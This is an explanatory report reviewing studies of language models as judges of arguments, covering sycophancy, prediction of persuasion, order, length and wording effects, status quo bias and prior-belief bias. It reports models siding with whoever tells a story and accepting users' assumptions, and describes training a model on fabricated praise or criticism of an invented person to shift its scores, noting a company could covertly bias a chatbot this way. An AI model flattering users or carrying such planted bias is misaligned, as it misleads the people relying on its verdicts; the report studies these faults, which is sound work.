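Training hardly changed Gemma-4 4B's sycophancy, its tendency to give the user's opinion or feelings more weight than the evidence warrants. The researchers measured this with everyday disputes from advice forums, each told once from each side's perspective. A consistent model should favour the same person both times, but Gemma-4 4B sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after it. The rate at which it accepted the assumptions in a user's account rose somewhat, from 5.2% to 7.5%.

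The steadiness didn't carry over to comparing arguments. On the 15,000 pairs, the model flipped its verdict 38.5% of the time after training, up from 29.9%. Where both versions held a verdict, each matched the crowd about 82% of the time. Training didn't bring the model closer to human judgement on the other task either.

Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, had a similar drawback. It cut flips on the moral choices to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict relies on the most convenient premise, the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and they trained only one small model, once for each version of the method.

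### Predicting who will change their mind

The comparisons so far have used people's opinions of an argument. A stricter test of "more convincing" is whether the argument convinced anyone. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView has unusually good records of this. Users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models took the role of the poster and judged whether a reply had changed their view. They judged each reply separately and were not asked which was better.

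GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the eight, was right 58.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa puts such a figure in perspective by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time, however often it said yes. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, which gives κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178, less than a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, at 0.079, or about 54% agreement. By the usual convention, all eight models showed "slight" agreement with the posters.

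Kappas from different studies are not always comparable. Ocampo and colleagues report 0.493 for Llama-70B, but this can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 0.178 because they also report 0.286 for random guessing, which should get about zero under the formula above. If we treat the 35.8% agreement from random guessing as chance, Llama-70B's 52.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.27.

The eight models made similar numbers of mistakes, but of different kinds. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of answering in the poster's role, all eight rejected more replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite now rejected about 76% of the successful ones, so most of its mistakes were wrong rejections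 instead of wrong acceptances, though the total barely changed. The researchers think that putting a model in the poster's role pushes it to agree with the argument it is given, much as a sycophantic model agrees with a user.

The researchers also examined which features of a reply were associated with a change of mind. The table gives these associations as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means higher odds of a change of mind when the feature was present, and a figure below 1 means lower odds.

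| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| A link to another source | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| More words that are not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| More definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| More use of "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |

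People and models both favoured long replies with links. The clearest difference was that posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material beyond the terms of their post, while models preferred replies that stayed close to it. Lists had about the same effect on both, although it was statistically significant only for the models. Long original posts made the models much more resistant to a reply, but people only a little more so.

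Emotional appeals seemed to work less well on models than on people. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the minds of 41.7% of posters, but the models predicted only 24.3% on average, though there were only about 60 such replies. The models gave more weight than people did to credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience. Replies that combined credibility with emotion and logic persuaded 57.1% of posters, while the models predicted 65.9%.

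If these patterns hold for articles, a chatbot might give article A less credit for its opening story about the tenant than ordinary readers would. But A also offers figures and answers an objection, so it isn't a purely emotional appeal. It makes little difference that the articles are about a policy, since the models agreed with posters about equally often whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy.

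The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports a similar pattern for replies to hateful messages. When comparing two replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.390 with 11 other models and 0.107 with human experts. On coherence, its kappa reached 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B but was 0.214 with the experts. When the models scored one reply at a time, they agreed far less with each other, partly because many gave every reply the same score.

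### Why quality is easier to judge than persuasion

Models come much closer to human judgement when they rate arguments than when they predict who will be persuaded. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this, and no study separates these possible causes.

The results probably depend a good deal on the human standard used. An average of 15 ratings smooths out individual tastes, but a delta records one person's decision. In the study of arguments about plastics, even always predicting the majority's choice correctly would have matched an individual's choice only 65% of the time. GPT-5.5's 58.9% looks less weak compared with that figure, although the tasks are different. The results of Ocampo and colleagues suggest the same. Their models rated quality but were compared with one crowdworker's choice, and the best model did only modestly better than always answering "A".

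Models also have more of the information they need when they judge quality than when they judge persuasiveness. Most of what they need to judge quality is in the text, but persuasion also depends on the reader. Chen and colleagues gave the models the post, which explained the poster's reasoning, but nothing about the poster's background, values or earlier discussions.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. A reply that won the poster over only after further discussion counted as a failure, and a small concession could earn the same delta as a complete change of mind.

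Judging each reply alone may have hurt the models too. Suppose a model thinks that one reply has an 80% chance of changing the poster's mind and the other 60%. It will answer yes to both and get one wrong, even if it ranked them correctly. Models can get the order right while using the scale differently from people, as they did with the debate speeches. The same models might have done better if the researchers had shown them both replies and asked which one earned the delta, which is closer to what a user with two articles asks.

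These explanations can account for a low score, but not for models and people responding in opposite ways to new material. Random noise in the deltas would weaken a pattern without reversing it. At least part of the gap seems to come from a real difference between what models rate as convincing and what convinces people.

Even a study that asks about persuasion may be measuring quality. Bamberger and colleagues distinguish an argument's persuasiveness, meaning its effect on a reader, from people's preference for one text over another. Their participants said which argument was more persuasive, but nobody checked whether their views on plastics had changed. GPT-5-mini's result of 72% therefore shows that it can often tell which argument most people will prefer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can tell which one would change their minds.

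It is also unclear how well a person would do at the models' task, because Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posters themselves, not with other people guessing how the posters would react. A stranger who read the same post and reply might do no better than GPT-5.5.

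## How order, length and wording change the verdict

A chatbot's verdict can change even when the articles stay the same, for example if the user pastes them in the other order, loses some of the formatting, rewords the question, or just asks again. To measure the effect of one such change, researchers keep everything else fixed. They also need to know how often the verdict changes when they alter nothing, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random.

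### Asking the same question again

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked ordinary chat products to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5. He used Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 (at two settings) and Mistral's chatbot. He ran the same prompt twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, each time in a new chat.

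The two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. One score was positive and the other negative in less than 1% of cases for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

These rates are low partly because some actions got clearly positive or negative scores. A model that gives an action −3 has to raise its score by more than three points to make it positive. But across all the chatbots and days, the expansion of parole and asylum admissions got a positive score 54% of the time, a negative score 29% of the time and zero otherwise. Comparing two articles of similar quality may be more like scoring that action.

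Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true, then compared the answers with the published findings.

| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct answers on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses with ten correct answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
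| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues call its consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but about half of those got the wrong answer all ten times, which is consistent. Validity was a larger problem, since the answers were wrong about one time in six even when all ten agreed.

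The D in *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's news item about the study, reflects the model's 80% accuracy corrected for guessing, which leaves 60%. The 60% still overstates the model's performance, because a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76% before the correction. The model was so inaccurate on unsupported hypotheses that at least 76% of the 719 hypotheses must have been supported for it to reach 80% overall.

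Ten attempts give a model more chances to change its answer than two, so the 13.2% isn't directly comparable with Vasilyev's figures. Even if the answers to every mixed hypothesis had split five to five, two randomly chosen attempts would have disagreed only about 7% of the time. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, and it was judging single claims.

Companies can also change the system behind a chatbot. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its product. The chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, its scores moved towards zero, and its stated confidence fell by about one point out of five. For five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave a score of zero to 8% or 14% of the actions, depending on the setting, compared with 2.5% or less at other times. The interface didn't indicate the change, and Vasilyev doesn't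 know the cause.

A chatbot's scores usually vary less over time than they differ from another chatbot's. For every chatbot except Mistral's, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while scores from different companies' chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day.

### The order of the two articles

Researchers have studied position bias in LLM judges since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that models' verdicts agreed well with human preferences but had three biases. Vasilyev lists these as position, verbosity (a preference for longer text) and self-enhancement (a judge's preference for its own text). Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the 2023 findings are mainly a guide to which biases to look for.

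One of several possible reasons for position bias is that a typical language model processes text from beginning to end. It can relate each sentence of the second article to the first, but it processes the first without any information from the second. If article A comes first, the model processes A's proposal to exempt new homes before it reaches B's evidence on supply. If B comes first, the same proposal reads like a reply to B.

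Training is another possible cause. The crowdworkers in the study by Ocampo and colleagues chose argument "A" more often than "B" or "Tie", and a model trained on choices like these could learn to favour either the first text or the letter A. Swapping the texts while leaving the labels in place doesn't show which of the two the model favours. A researcher would also have to swap the labels without moving the texts.

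The Bradley–Terry model shows why order matters most when two articles are close. Suppose that being first multiplies an article's strength by k. The probability that the first article wins is then:

P(first wins) = kγ₁ / (kγ₁ + γ₂)

Suppose coming first multiplies an article's odds of winning by 1.5. If the two articles are equally strong, each wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If one is nine times as strong as the other, so that it would win 90% of the time without this bias, it wins 93% of the time when it comes first and 86% when it comes second. Swapping the order therefore changes the win rate by 20 percentage points in the close case and 7 in the clear one. A model that always gave its more probable answer would change its verdict after a swap whenever the stronger article was less than 1.5 times as strong as the other.

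Gemma-4 31B's flips fit this pattern. The smaller 4B model often flipped even on clear pairs, so either its bias was much stronger or it was often unable to identify the better argument.

Changing the order can also change a verdict without favouring either position. Vasilyev shuffled his list of 40 actions each day and used the same order for both of that day's runs. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. How far an action moved in the list made little difference, so the models seem to have reacted to the changed prompt as a whole rather than favouring early or late items.

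That experiment can't fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing. Vasilyev thinks order is the more likely cause, since one more day of news should hardly affect a judgement about something a president did years ago. The effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between identical runs, but he tested a long list of separate items rather than two competing texts.

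Swapping the order of two articles once can't identify position bias. A model that is undecided between them and picks one at random will change its verdict half the time, even if it favors neither position. Position bias shows up only over many comparisons, when one position wins more often than the other.

### Length and layout

A preference for long texts could come from the people who rate answers during training. If they reward thorough answers, and those tend to be long, a model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. A longer article also gives the model more points to mention when it explains its verdict.

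The order of two articles has nothing to do with their quality, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error. The effect of length is harder to judge because a longer article may contain more reasons, more evidence or a reply to an objection. If article A is longer than B, the chatbot should give it credit for a discussion of how to protect new construction, but not for telling the tenant's story twice.

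To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could pad one article with sentences that repeat what it already contains. If the chatbot then chose that article more often, the change would be due to length alone. Cutting both articles to the same length is a worse test, because it may remove an argument from one and only repetition from the other.

Comparing longer and shorter texts isn't enough to make this distinction. The models that judged replies from ChangeMyView gave length no more weight than the posters did. Some of that weight may have been deserved, but people can overrate length too.

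Layout is easier to test because a heading or a list adds no evidence. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) had language models rewrite answers while keeping the meaning nearly the same, then measured how much the judges' scores changed. They also ran the original comparison five times to measure how much the scores varied between runs.

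Feuer and colleagues call the sensitivity "generally fairly large" and report that it varies considerably between judges. Their rewriting could change the phrasing as well as the layout, so the result doesn't show the effect of bullet points alone. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Other results suggest a smaller effect on verdicts. The models in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* nearly always kept their verdict after edits such as a change of layout, and lists made little difference to the models that judged replies from ChangeMyView. These results are compatible with Feuer and colleagues' findings, because a score can move without changing which text wins. If article B drops from 8 to 7 out of 10, it still beats an article with a 6, but it might not beat one with a 7.5.

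Feuer and colleagues propose pulling a judge's scores closer together and adding random noise, so that small gaps no longer look meaningful. The amount of each adjustment depends on how sensitive the judge is. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. A chatbot user can't easily do this, but can avoid reading much into a gap of half a point.

### Text that a language model wrote

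A judge might favour text written by a language model because it wrote the text itself, because the text resembles what it would have written, or because the text is good. Familiarity could explain the first two. A model assigns high probabilities to phrasing like its own, which might lead it to judge that phrasing as better.

Feuer and colleagues cite research on "preference leakage", which found that models favour their own output and that of similar models that produced their training data. A user who asks a different chatbot from the one that wrote an article may therefore still get a biased verdict if the two are related.

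This bias is hard to tell from good judgement without human ratings of the same texts, which Sternlicht and colleagues lacked for GPT-4.1's speeches. The study of legal arguments had such ratings, and its human experts also rated GPT-5.1's arguments highly, so the preference was not just the model judges'. But models wrote all the arguments in that study, so it can't show how a judge would treat a competing argument written by a person.

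The problem can arise even when people wrote both articles. Suppose article A is too long to paste, so the user pastes a summary the chatbot wrote, along with the full text of B. The chatbot is then comparing its own prose with a journalist's, and any preference for A might be due to the summary's style.

### The wording of the question

The questions "Does article A make the better case?" and "Does article B make the better case?" require the same comparison, but a model that tends to answer "yes" would endorse whichever article the user named.

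Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of change on 24 political issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the dispute over Kashmir. They used GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model a direct question on each issue in three wordings and took the majority answer as its stance. Then they changed the prompt in four ways and counted how often the stance changed.

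| Change to the prompt | All models tested | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the question | 27 of 216 | 2 of 24 |
| Added arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 4 of 24 |
| Added an argument against the model's stance | 45 of 216 | 3 of 24 |
| Translated the question | 30 of 126 | 3 of 18 |

Alali and colleagues tested whether models changed their stance when a question was reversed, for example by asking whether Russia was "unjustified" rather than "justified" in starting its military campaign against Ukraine in 2022. GPT-4o and DeepSeek never changed their stance, while Mistral-7B did so on eight issues. Grok-3-mini was the steadiest model overall, but reversing the question affected it more than anything else did.

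Some of the 27 changes may not be contradictions. Another pair asked whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a person could consistently answer yes to both. Chance also contributed, since the temperature was 0.9 and every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers paraphrased a question.

Supplying both sides' arguments is the closest of the four changes to pasting in two articles, and it changed the stance in about 17% of cases. But the arguments were only a few words long. For the dispute over the Aegean islands, Alali and colleagues told the models that Turkey cites treaties and Greece cites legality, then asked who was justified. That gives a model almost nothing to weigh, so a changed stance suggests that the stance was weak rather than that one side argued well. They expect that fuller arguments could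 shift the models further. They also named the two sides in a fixed order, so they couldn't measure the effect of order.

Translating the prompt changed the models' stances most often. On the seven issues involving two countries with different languages, the stances differed between the languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in one language makes a model rely more on what it learned from texts in that language.

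Whether a chatbot leans towards "yes" or "no" seems to depend on the task. GPT-5 mini accepted most of the unsupported hypotheses in Cicek and colleagues' study, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, even when "yes" to a logically equivalent question was the better answer. The question "Which article makes the better case, A or B?" avoids yes and no, but it still has to name one article first.

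### Existing policies and new ones

The wording can also determine which option counts as a change. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in a 2026 article in Environmental Research Communications, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. One scenario involved a rule making wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which reduces the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a chatbot advised against introducing the rule, but advised keeping it when it was already in force and the question was whether to repeal it.

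The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about trade-offs between emissions and animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of each trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. That made 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another model classified the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

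On average, the chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the bias toward existing policies appeared whether they helped or harmed the climate, so opinions about climate policy can't explain it.

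Anthropocene Magazine also reports that the chatbots were "7.5 times more likely" to recommend staying the course. That figure is a ratio of odds, while the percentages themselves differ by a factor of only about two (70% against 34%). Odds of 70 to 30 and 34 to 66 give a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher, probably because the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for differences between chatbots and scenarios.

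People have a similar bias, and models may have picked it up from human writing. In an experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. Ratings were lower when people read that the layout was planned than when they read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver.

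Some caution about change is reasonable, because repealing a policy has costs and a new one may have unforeseen effects. But the prompts didn't mention such costs, and the costs probably wouldn't justify so large a difference across every kind of trade-off. The bias also doesn't affect all advice, since the chatbots' suggestions for recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of it.

In the rent-control example, article A argues for a change and article B for leaving things as they are. In a city that already had rent control and was debating its repeal, A would support the existing policy. If the bias carries over from advice to comparisons of articles, which Wynes and colleagues did not test, a chatbot would be more likely to pick A there than in a city without rent control. That might be defensible if the user asked what the city should do, but it would be a mistake if the user asked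 which article has better evidence, since the evidence is the same in both cities.

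## How the model's own beliefs enter the verdict

A language model's training data includes many texts about rent control, so the model already treats some claims about it as true or acceptable before it processes the two articles. This report calls these the model's prior beliefs. Researchers infer them from the model's answers, and they need not resemble a person's convictions.

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias and have studied since at least 1983. Suppose someone argues that all rent controls are price controls, and some price controls cause shortages, so some rent controls cause shortages. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the price controls that cause shortages might all be limits on the price of bread. A reader who already thinks that rent control causes shortages can easily miss this. *Understanding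 Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models on short arguments of this kind, and most did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar weakness in LLM judges, called "fallacy-oversight bias", in which the judge checks whether the conclusion is correct and overlooks faults such as circular reasoning.

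If a chatbot has this weakness, it may pick the article whose conclusion it agrees with and describe that article as better argued.

### Adding "not" to one sentence

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether the beliefs of 15 models affect how they judge arguments. They assembled 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims and controlled which side each argument took, so that they could compare arguments with the same structure for opposite positions. Of the claims, 473 were subjective, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful, such as stereotypes. The models rated how persuasive each argument was from 1 to 7.

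The simplest test used bare assertions, single sentences with no reasons or evidence. The model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot", the model gave it a 6 and praised its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", though the sentence contains neither. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

That five-point difference is an extreme example. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest average gap in the study was 3.4 points out of a possible 6, for Tulu-3 8B on misinformation.

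A model could reasonably rate the sentence that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 as more "persuasive" than the sentence that it does, because more readers will agree with it. But Zahraei and colleagues also tried four wordings of the instructions, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed, and none removed the gap for harmful or false claims. Telling the model to set its agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of the conditions tested.

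The researchers then looked at the explanations that eight of the models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases, the model cited specific studies or institutions that the sentence didn't mention. In 11%, it referred vaguely to a scientific consensus. In the remaining 88%, it noted that the sentence had no evidence but gave it a high score anyway. One model gave 6 out of 7 to "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act", explaining that the sentence lacked support but was persuasive because it was simple, clear and generally accepted. A chatbot can therefore point out a weakness in an article without taking it into account in its verdict.

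Part of the gap seems to come from the training that follows a model's first exposure to text. Zahraei and colleagues tested Tulu-3 8B after each of three successive stages of this training. Its gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after the first stage, in which the model imitates sample answers. The gap rose to 3.29 after the second, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and was 3.14 after the third, which rewards answers that a program can check. The researchers attribute the gap to the training data rather than the method because it persisted through all three stages, but separating the two causes would require training models on the same data with different methods.

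"Belief" may also be too simple a description of what affects the scores. Gemma-2-9b gave 7 to the sentence "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 to the same sentence about white people, with the explanation that it "perpetuates racism". The low score more likely reflects the kind of text in which such a sentence usually appears than any doubt about white people's right to own property. WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to refuse harmful requests, has a matching imbalance, with 42 claims of white superiority for models to refuse and none of Black superiority.

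### Full essays and debates

A single sentence gives a judge almost nothing to assess except its content, so a model might rely less on its beliefs when it has a complete argument to judge. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with 200 claims, half misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. Seven models rated well-written essays that had the same structure but defended opposite conclusions. The models also scored debates in which both speakers used the same speech structure, and the researchers swapped the speakers' positions to rule out order effects.

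The table shows the average gaps for four of the models on harmful claims. In each column, a higher number means a greater advantage for the side that rejects the claim.

| Model | Bare assertions | Well-written essays | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four models had similar gaps on bare assertions but very different ones on essays and debates. Llama-3.1-8B scored the two essays almost equally, while Gemma-2-9b took more than three points off an essay for its conclusion. A full argument seems to help some models judge more fairly, but not all, and a user can't tell from a chatbot's prose which kind of model it uses.

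Asking for reasons did not fix the bias either. It increased the bias in 40% of the conditions, and OLMo-3-7B's gap in the debates grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. The model's explanations cited factual accuracy, which the instructions had not asked it to judge.

These effects are large, but the claims were ones that most informed people reject, which isn't the case with rent control. A model's training probably pushes it much less firmly towards one side of a housing policy dispute than towards the view that bleach is not a medicine, so the gap may be smaller for two ordinary opinion pieces.

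### Training a model on an invented person

In the bleach example, the model's belief is also true, so the high score might come from a tendency to reward true statements. That would be better than rewarding whatever the model learned. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man named Dr. Soriel Anvik and trained OLMo-3 7B on texts about him. Because he doesn't exist, this training can't make the model more accurate about him.

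After one copy of the model was trained on 1,002 documents that praised Soriel Anvik, its score for the bare assertion "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After a second copy was trained on 836 documents that criticized him, its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and its score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. The text being scored stayed the same, so the changes in score must have come from the training.

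The average changes were much smaller, between 1 and 1.7 points. The scores were also erratic before the training, when the model gave one unsupported compliment a 1 and another a 7. The training was intensive, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism. The experiment shows that a belief can change a score even when it has no basis in fact, but not how much of the gap on real claims comes from belief alone.

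A company could train a chatbot on flattering documents about its own products. The chatbot might then rate articles that favour those products as more persuasive, with no visible sign that anything had changed.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of the 15 models in the study are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, because the far larger DeepSeek v3.2 had one of the widest gaps on harmful claims, at 2.51 points.

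*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 judges, including GPT-5, marked answers to factual questions against an answer sheet. The researchers sometimes replaced the correct answer on the sheet with a wrong one. A judge following its instructions would then accept answers that matched the wrong entry and reject the true ones. Half of the answers matched the sheet, so guessing would produce the right mark 50% of the time.

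Given correct answer sheets, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions correctly. That fell to 49.8% when the sheets contained wrong answers taken at random from other questions. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that plainly matched the sheet. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own belief, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain it. Adding worked examples, more detailed instructions or a request to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

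GPT-5, however, lost at most 2.8 percentage points on each of the four sets of questions. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, but a version trained to reason before answering lost only 13.8. Such training appears to help more than asking an ordinary model to explain itself.

Newer models may not have solved the problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to answer questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop of the six, with accuracy about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with it. Comparing an answer with a sheet mostly means matching names, while answering from a passage involves more interpretation, which may leave more room for the model's own knowledge. The implausible passages were also very odd; one attributed the grooves on Mars's moon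 Phobos to a dance party.

Sun and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which a model follows a plausible text when it should rely on its own beliefs. When they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge. Accuracy fell to 71.8% if the passage contradicted that knowledge implausibly, and to 33.7% if it did so plausibly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a comparison of articles, this problem would favour whichever author sounded reasonable.

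### A judge that favoured arguments against the writers' beliefs

An experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, seems to contradict Zahraei and colleagues. They staged debates between o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its position several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that all four answered consistently. Each model then argued both for and against its own position.

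With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, all four debaters won more often when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments that the same model had written on opposite sides, it rated the ones against the writer's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. All three preferences were statistically significant.

The results are easier to reconcile once the designs are side by side:

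| | Zahraei and colleagues | Carro and colleagues, debates | Carro and colleagues, single arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs mattered | The judge's | The debaters' | The debaters' |
| The texts | Same structure, opposite sides | Written freely by the debaters | Written freely by the debaters |
| What the judge had to name or rate | How persuasive the text is | The right stance | The clearer, more relevant or better supported argument |
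| Which side did better | The one the judge agreed with | The one the debater believed | The one the debater did not believe |

The most important difference is that Carro and colleagues never measured the two judges' beliefs, so their results can't directly show whether a judge favours its own side. But the judges probably shared many of the debaters' views. One of the dilemmas asks whether a judge in a criminal case should accept a bribe, and most chatbots would give the same answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with the debaters on cases like this, its debate verdicts fit the findings of Zahraei and colleagues well.

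Haiku also chose the same stance 84% to 86% of the time on average when a question was debated repeatedly with different debaters and arguments. The lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part in this consistency. Another possible explanation is that many dilemmas have one side that is easier to defend.

The verdicts of GPT-5-chat are harder to explain in this way. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, it rated arguments it disagreed with as better. But the arguments against the debaters' beliefs may really have been better. Arguing for taking a bribe probably takes more examples and explanation than arguing against it. Carro and colleagues make a similar suggestion based on the longer, more elaborate accounts that people tend to give when lying, but they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. A judge modestly biased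 towards its own beliefs could still choose the other side if that side's text were sufficiently better.

The instructions differed too. Haiku had to decide both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right, but it could answer only with a stance. These are two of the four questions a user may have in mind, and only the second gives the judge a good reason to consult its own beliefs. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments on one defined quality at a time. This may have kept its beliefs out of the verdict, but that is uncertain because the judge, the task and the texts also differed. Narrow instructions did not keep beliefs out of the verdict for the models Zahraei and colleagues tested. A decisive test would give one recent judge matched articles on both sides, measure its beliefs first, and ask it for both kinds of verdict.

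### Whether prior beliefs should count

Prior beliefs, which so far have looked like a fault, can also improve a verdict. Someone who knows a subject well is usually a better judge of an article about it than someone who knows nothing, and we would want a medical editor to use what they know about bleach when judging an article that mentions it. This argument for using prior beliefs applies to some questions and not others, and Bayes' rule helps to identify which.

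Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a chatbot gives a 5% chance that rent control increased the supply of rental housing in some city. One article defends this claim with careful local figures and is four times more likely to exist if the claim is true, so its ratio is 4. The opposing article only asserts that supply fell, and someone would have written it whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1.

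The odds before reading are 5 to 95. Multiplying by 4 gives 20 to 95, a probability of 20 / (20 + 95), or about 17%. The first article is clearly better supported, since it more than tripled the probability of its conclusion, but the opposite conclusion is still much more likely, at 83%. A chatbot can therefore prefer the first article and reject its conclusion without contradicting itself.

A reader who thought the conclusion 50% likely before reading the article would think it 80% likely afterward. This reader and the chatbot would still disagree about how likely it is, but they can agree that the article should multiply the conclusion's odds by 4. This factor, the likelihood ratio, measures what the article contributes, separately from the prior belief each of them started with.

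Letting the prior affect the rating of the article therefore counts the prior twice. Suppose the chatbot rates the conclusion as unlikely and, for that reason alone, treats the article's factor as 2. A user who also started at 5% and trusts this rating will end at 10 / (10 + 95), or about 10%, instead of 17%, because the starting 5% and the lowered factor both allow for the claim being unlikely.

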